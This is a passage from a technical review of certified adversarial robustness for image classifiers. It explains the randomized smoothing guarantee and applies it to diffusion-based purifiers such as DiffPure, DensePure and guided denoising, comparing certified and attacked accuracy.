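The guarantee comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f stand for everything that happens after step 1, including scaling, denoising and classification. Suppose f gives the label "cat" to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then "cat" remains the most likely label for every perturbation shorter than

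R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 0.58.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. They have the same shape, and the second is shifted by δ. All that the defender knows about f is that it labels at least a share p of the first cloud "cat". The proof then looks for the function that satisfies this condition but labels as little of the second cloud "cat" as possible. This worst function draws a flat boundary at right angles to δ and says "cat" only on the side facing away from the shift. It labels a share

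Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the second cloud "cat", and this share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < R. Any real f does at least as well. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.5 can lower the cat share from 99% to 63% at worst, so "cat" still wins the vote.

This argument uses no gradients, and f can be "any deterministic or random function", so the theorem holds regardless of how easy f is to differentiate or whether its score network has exploitable errors. The worst-case function in the proof is the detector described earlier for DiffPure, which measures how far the noisy image has moved along δ to detect the perturbation. If the perturbation is many times longer than σ, that detector is almost always right, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

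The defender cannot compute p exactly and has to estimate it from votes. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to choose a candidate label and 100,000 new ones to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. If all n votes agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that receive the correct label and a certified radius of at least r. The 0.1% chance of error per image hardly affects certified accuracy.

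### The certificate available to DiffPure

DiffPure begins with the same noising step, which produces √α · (x + σε), where ε is standard Gaussian noise. Its random denoising and the classifier together form a valid f, so DiffPure also has a certificate if it uses no guidance and the defender takes enough votes.

At t* = 0.1, σ is about 0.17 for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows the largest radius that a given number of votes can certify at this noise level with 99.9% confidence if every vote agrees.

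| Votes | Lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.0005 |
| 128 | 0.947 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.42 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.65 |

A single run, which is how Nie and colleagues deploy DiffPure, provides no certificate. A vote over ten runs may be useful in practice, but its certified radius is almost zero. The radius also shrinks quickly when votes disagree, dropping from 0.65 to about 0.39 if 1% of 100,000 votes are for another label.

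For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues use less noise, with σ about 0.13. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, the certified radius is then only 0.49, so DiffPure's certified accuracy at its own ℓ2 budget would be zero. The radius is only a lower bound, so an attack at that budget would not necessarily succeed.

Only the initial noise counts towards σ. The noise that DiffPure adds during denoising hinders attackers, but it is part of f, so it can affect the certified radius only by changing the votes. Lee and Kim's purifier, which gradually raises the noise, did better than DiffPure under attack, but its first round uses a σ of only about 0.055. Later rounds work on the first round's output, so their noise doesn't count towards σ, and 100,000 votes from this purifier could certify a radius of at most about 0.21.

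The vote is equally necessary for one-step denoising. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2025) tests diffusion denoised smoothing as a preprocessor for DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, and describes no vote. Without one, the method is an ordinary purifier whose robustness depends on the attack. On a classification task with a budget of 3/255, low noise left accuracy on clean images unchanged, but accuracy under attack ranged from 46.3% to 2.2% across standard attacks. High noise resisted every attack tried but lowered clean accuracy from 94.9% to 80.6%. The attacks used 50 iterations with at most one random denoising per iteration, so the high-noise result may overstate the defence's robustness.

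### DensePure

Xiao and colleagues used this certificate in DensePure. For each noisy copy of an image, DensePure runs a ten-step random denoising process 40 times, classifies each result, and takes a majority vote. The winning label counts as one vote in the smoothing procedure. The majority vote is part of f, so the proof applies unchanged.

The inner vote offsets the randomness of multi-step denoising. On ImageNet, more denoising steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but lowered it without. DensePure certifies 64.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, more than eight points above the 56.2% that Xiao and colleagues list for one-step denoising with the same diffusion model and classifier. But Carlini and colleagues report 63.0% for that combination on the full test set, which would reduce the lead to less than two points. The results in DensePure's main comparison are all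 multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 images, but sampling error alone would rarely produce the gap of nearly seven points between the two one-step figures.

Each noisy copy requires 400 network calls, so 100,000 copies of one image would require 40 million. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and suggest reducing it by using ten inner runs of two steps each.

### Guidance and the noise budget

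The proof requires f to be the same function for x and for x + δ. A guided purifier breaks this condition because it also uses the received image during denoising, so the perturbation changes the purifier as well as its noisy input. In the extreme case where guidance is so strong that the purifier returns the received image, all 100,000 votes would agree, and the formula would give a radius of 0.65 for a classifier with no protection.

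*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) connects unguided purification to randomized smoothing and leaves the guided version to future work. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, later found a way to certify guidance. Their method uses the received image repeatedly, but always with noise added, and keeps a running total of how much each use reveals. If the i-th use has effective noise σ_i, the total must satisfy

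Σ 1/σ_i² ≤ 1/σ²

and the certificate is then the same as for one noisy copy with noise σ. Four uses with σ_i = 0.34, for example, reveal as much as one with 0.17. The method starts from pure noise, mixes a little of the received image into the estimate at each step, and stops guiding when the next use would exceed the budget. Guidance in general is therefore compatible with a certificate, but only if the defender accounts for every use. Shpilevskiy and colleagues note that earlier guided purifiers came without such an analysis.

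The benefit is still uncertain. On 250 ImageNet images at σ = 2.0, the guided method with an inner vote of five certified the correct label for 32.0%, compared with 31.2% for DensePure with the same inner vote and 26.8% for one-step denoising. At σ = 1.0, one-step denoising certified 62.0% and the guided method 60.4%. These figures include every image certified at any positive radius, and each has a standard error of about three points. The printed algorithm sets the budget to 1/σ, although the proof requires 1/σ². If the code did the same, the method used too little noise at σ = 1.5 and 2.0, the two levels at which it performed best relative to the others.

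### Converting between budgets

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies robustness within a Euclidean distance, while the main evaluations of DiffPure limit the change to each pixel value (ℓ∞). Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74. At DiffPure's noise level, σ = 0.17, 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 0.65, and reaching 1.74 would take about 10²⁵ unanimous votes. More noise would extend the radius but destroy more of the image. The highest certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report for their method on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 is 36.4%, and it can only be lower at 1.74.

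To convert in the other direction, one divides by the square root of the number of pixel values. A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations of up to

0.5/√3072 ≈ 2.3/255

on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers only 0.33/255 there. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% of ImageNet images at ℓ2 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. But the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can store is 1/255, and making that change to every pixel value already has a length of 1.52. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 has a length of 6.09, about twice the largest radius they report, at which certified accuracy is 13.1%.

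The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also allows some perturbations that the ℓ∞ budget excludes, such as changing a single pixel value by 127/255, almost sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Neither budget contains the other, so the certified figures cannot be converted into a score at ℓ∞ 8/255.

A larger guarantee would require more information about f than its vote shares. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its majority label.

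### Certified and attacked accuracy at the same budget

The certified results and the results under attack have one budget in common, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The table shows Carlini and colleagues' certified results. Finetuning means that they trained the classifier further on images that had been noised and then denoised. The ViT is a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset.

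| Classifier after one-step denoising | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 83.8% | 55.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, finetuned | 85.9% | 63.8% |
| ViT | 88.1% | 63.0% |
| ViT, finetuned | 91.2% | 65.5% |

With a WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure kept 79.45% accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack, 24 points more than the certified accuracy in the first row. This doesn't show that DiffPure is more robust, because the attack gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certificate gives a lower bound for a different defence. The certified results also use σ = 0.25, about twice DiffPure's noise at this budget, which lowers clean accuracy by several points. Certification is strict as well. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius reaches 0.5 only if the lower bound on p is at least 97.7%, so an image that gets 95% correct votes fails even if no perturbation of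 length 0.5 could change its majority label.

Finetuning gains eight points for the WideResNet because denoised images differ from the clean ones it was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

where ε is the noise added and ε̂ the network's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate therefore remains in the image, multiplied by σ. They search for noise that leads to the most damaging errors and train the classifier on the results, which they report significantly raises certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their search resembles PGD, but a weak search cannot inflate the certified figures as a weak attack inflates measured robustness. It would only produce a less well-trained classifier, and the votes would show this.

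*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a certified accuracy of 59.2% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the DiffHammer evaluation measured a worst-case robustness of 42.58% for the same kind of defence. The lower figure does not appear to break the rule that no attack can lower a certificate, because the attack seems to have tested a part of the defence that has no guarantee on its own. DiffSmooth takes an outer vote over different noisy copies of the received image and an inner vote over small changes to each purified copy. The proof covers the outer vote, but the description in DiffHammer mentions only the inner one. Worst-case scoring is also stricter than the certificate, which allows some wrong runs as long as the majority is right.

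Repeated submissions help an attacker much less when the defence uses the full vote. Cohen and colleagues let the defence abstain when the vote is too close, and limit the chance of returning a label other than the true majority to 0.1% per prediction. For an image whose certificate covers the perturbation, ten submissions would produce a wrong label at most about 1% of the time. An attacker can still force an abstention by pushing the vote towards a tie. The defence also abstains on some images that haven't been attacked. In one of their tests, it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 votes and 1% with 10,000.

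This protection assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise. Reusing the same noise for every image, which some recommend as a defense against repeated submissions, weakens that assumption because an attacker may learn about the noise from the model's answers.

### Cost, small radii and later attacks

Kassis and colleagues leave certified defences out of their evaluation. They object that certificates cover only small ℓ2 perturbations and so exclude imperceptible changes larger than the certified radius. They also call certification computationally prohibitive, since it needs thousands of samples per image.

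Certification time depends largely on the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 images per second on an NVIDIA A100, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. At that speed, certifying 256 images would take less than nine hours, while a 100-step attack on DiffPure with 128 purifications per gradient can take up to 16 days for the same number of images. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues needed 553 seconds to denoise 10,000 noisy copies of one image and 11 seconds to classify them. Everyday predictions need far fewer votes than certification. DiffPure itself is much slower. At the speed Kassis and colleagues measured for 128 parallel runs, 100,000 votes would take almost six hours per CIFAR-10 image.

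A small certified radius can exclude changes that people can hardly notice. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 is hard to see, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of 0.65, which exceeds the budget of 0.5. The low-frequency attack in *DiffBreak* makes smooth changes of this kind with no norm limit, so a certificate at 0.5 does not guarantee robustness to it.

Within the radius, however, the certified result doesn't depend on how strong the attack is. Better gradients and longer attacks lowered DiffPure's measured robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 by more than 20 points within about a year of its publication. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 classifier has a certified accuracy of 43% on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, and no later attack can reduce that figure. Later defences have raised certified accuracy at that radius, reaching 65.5% with the finetuned transformer.
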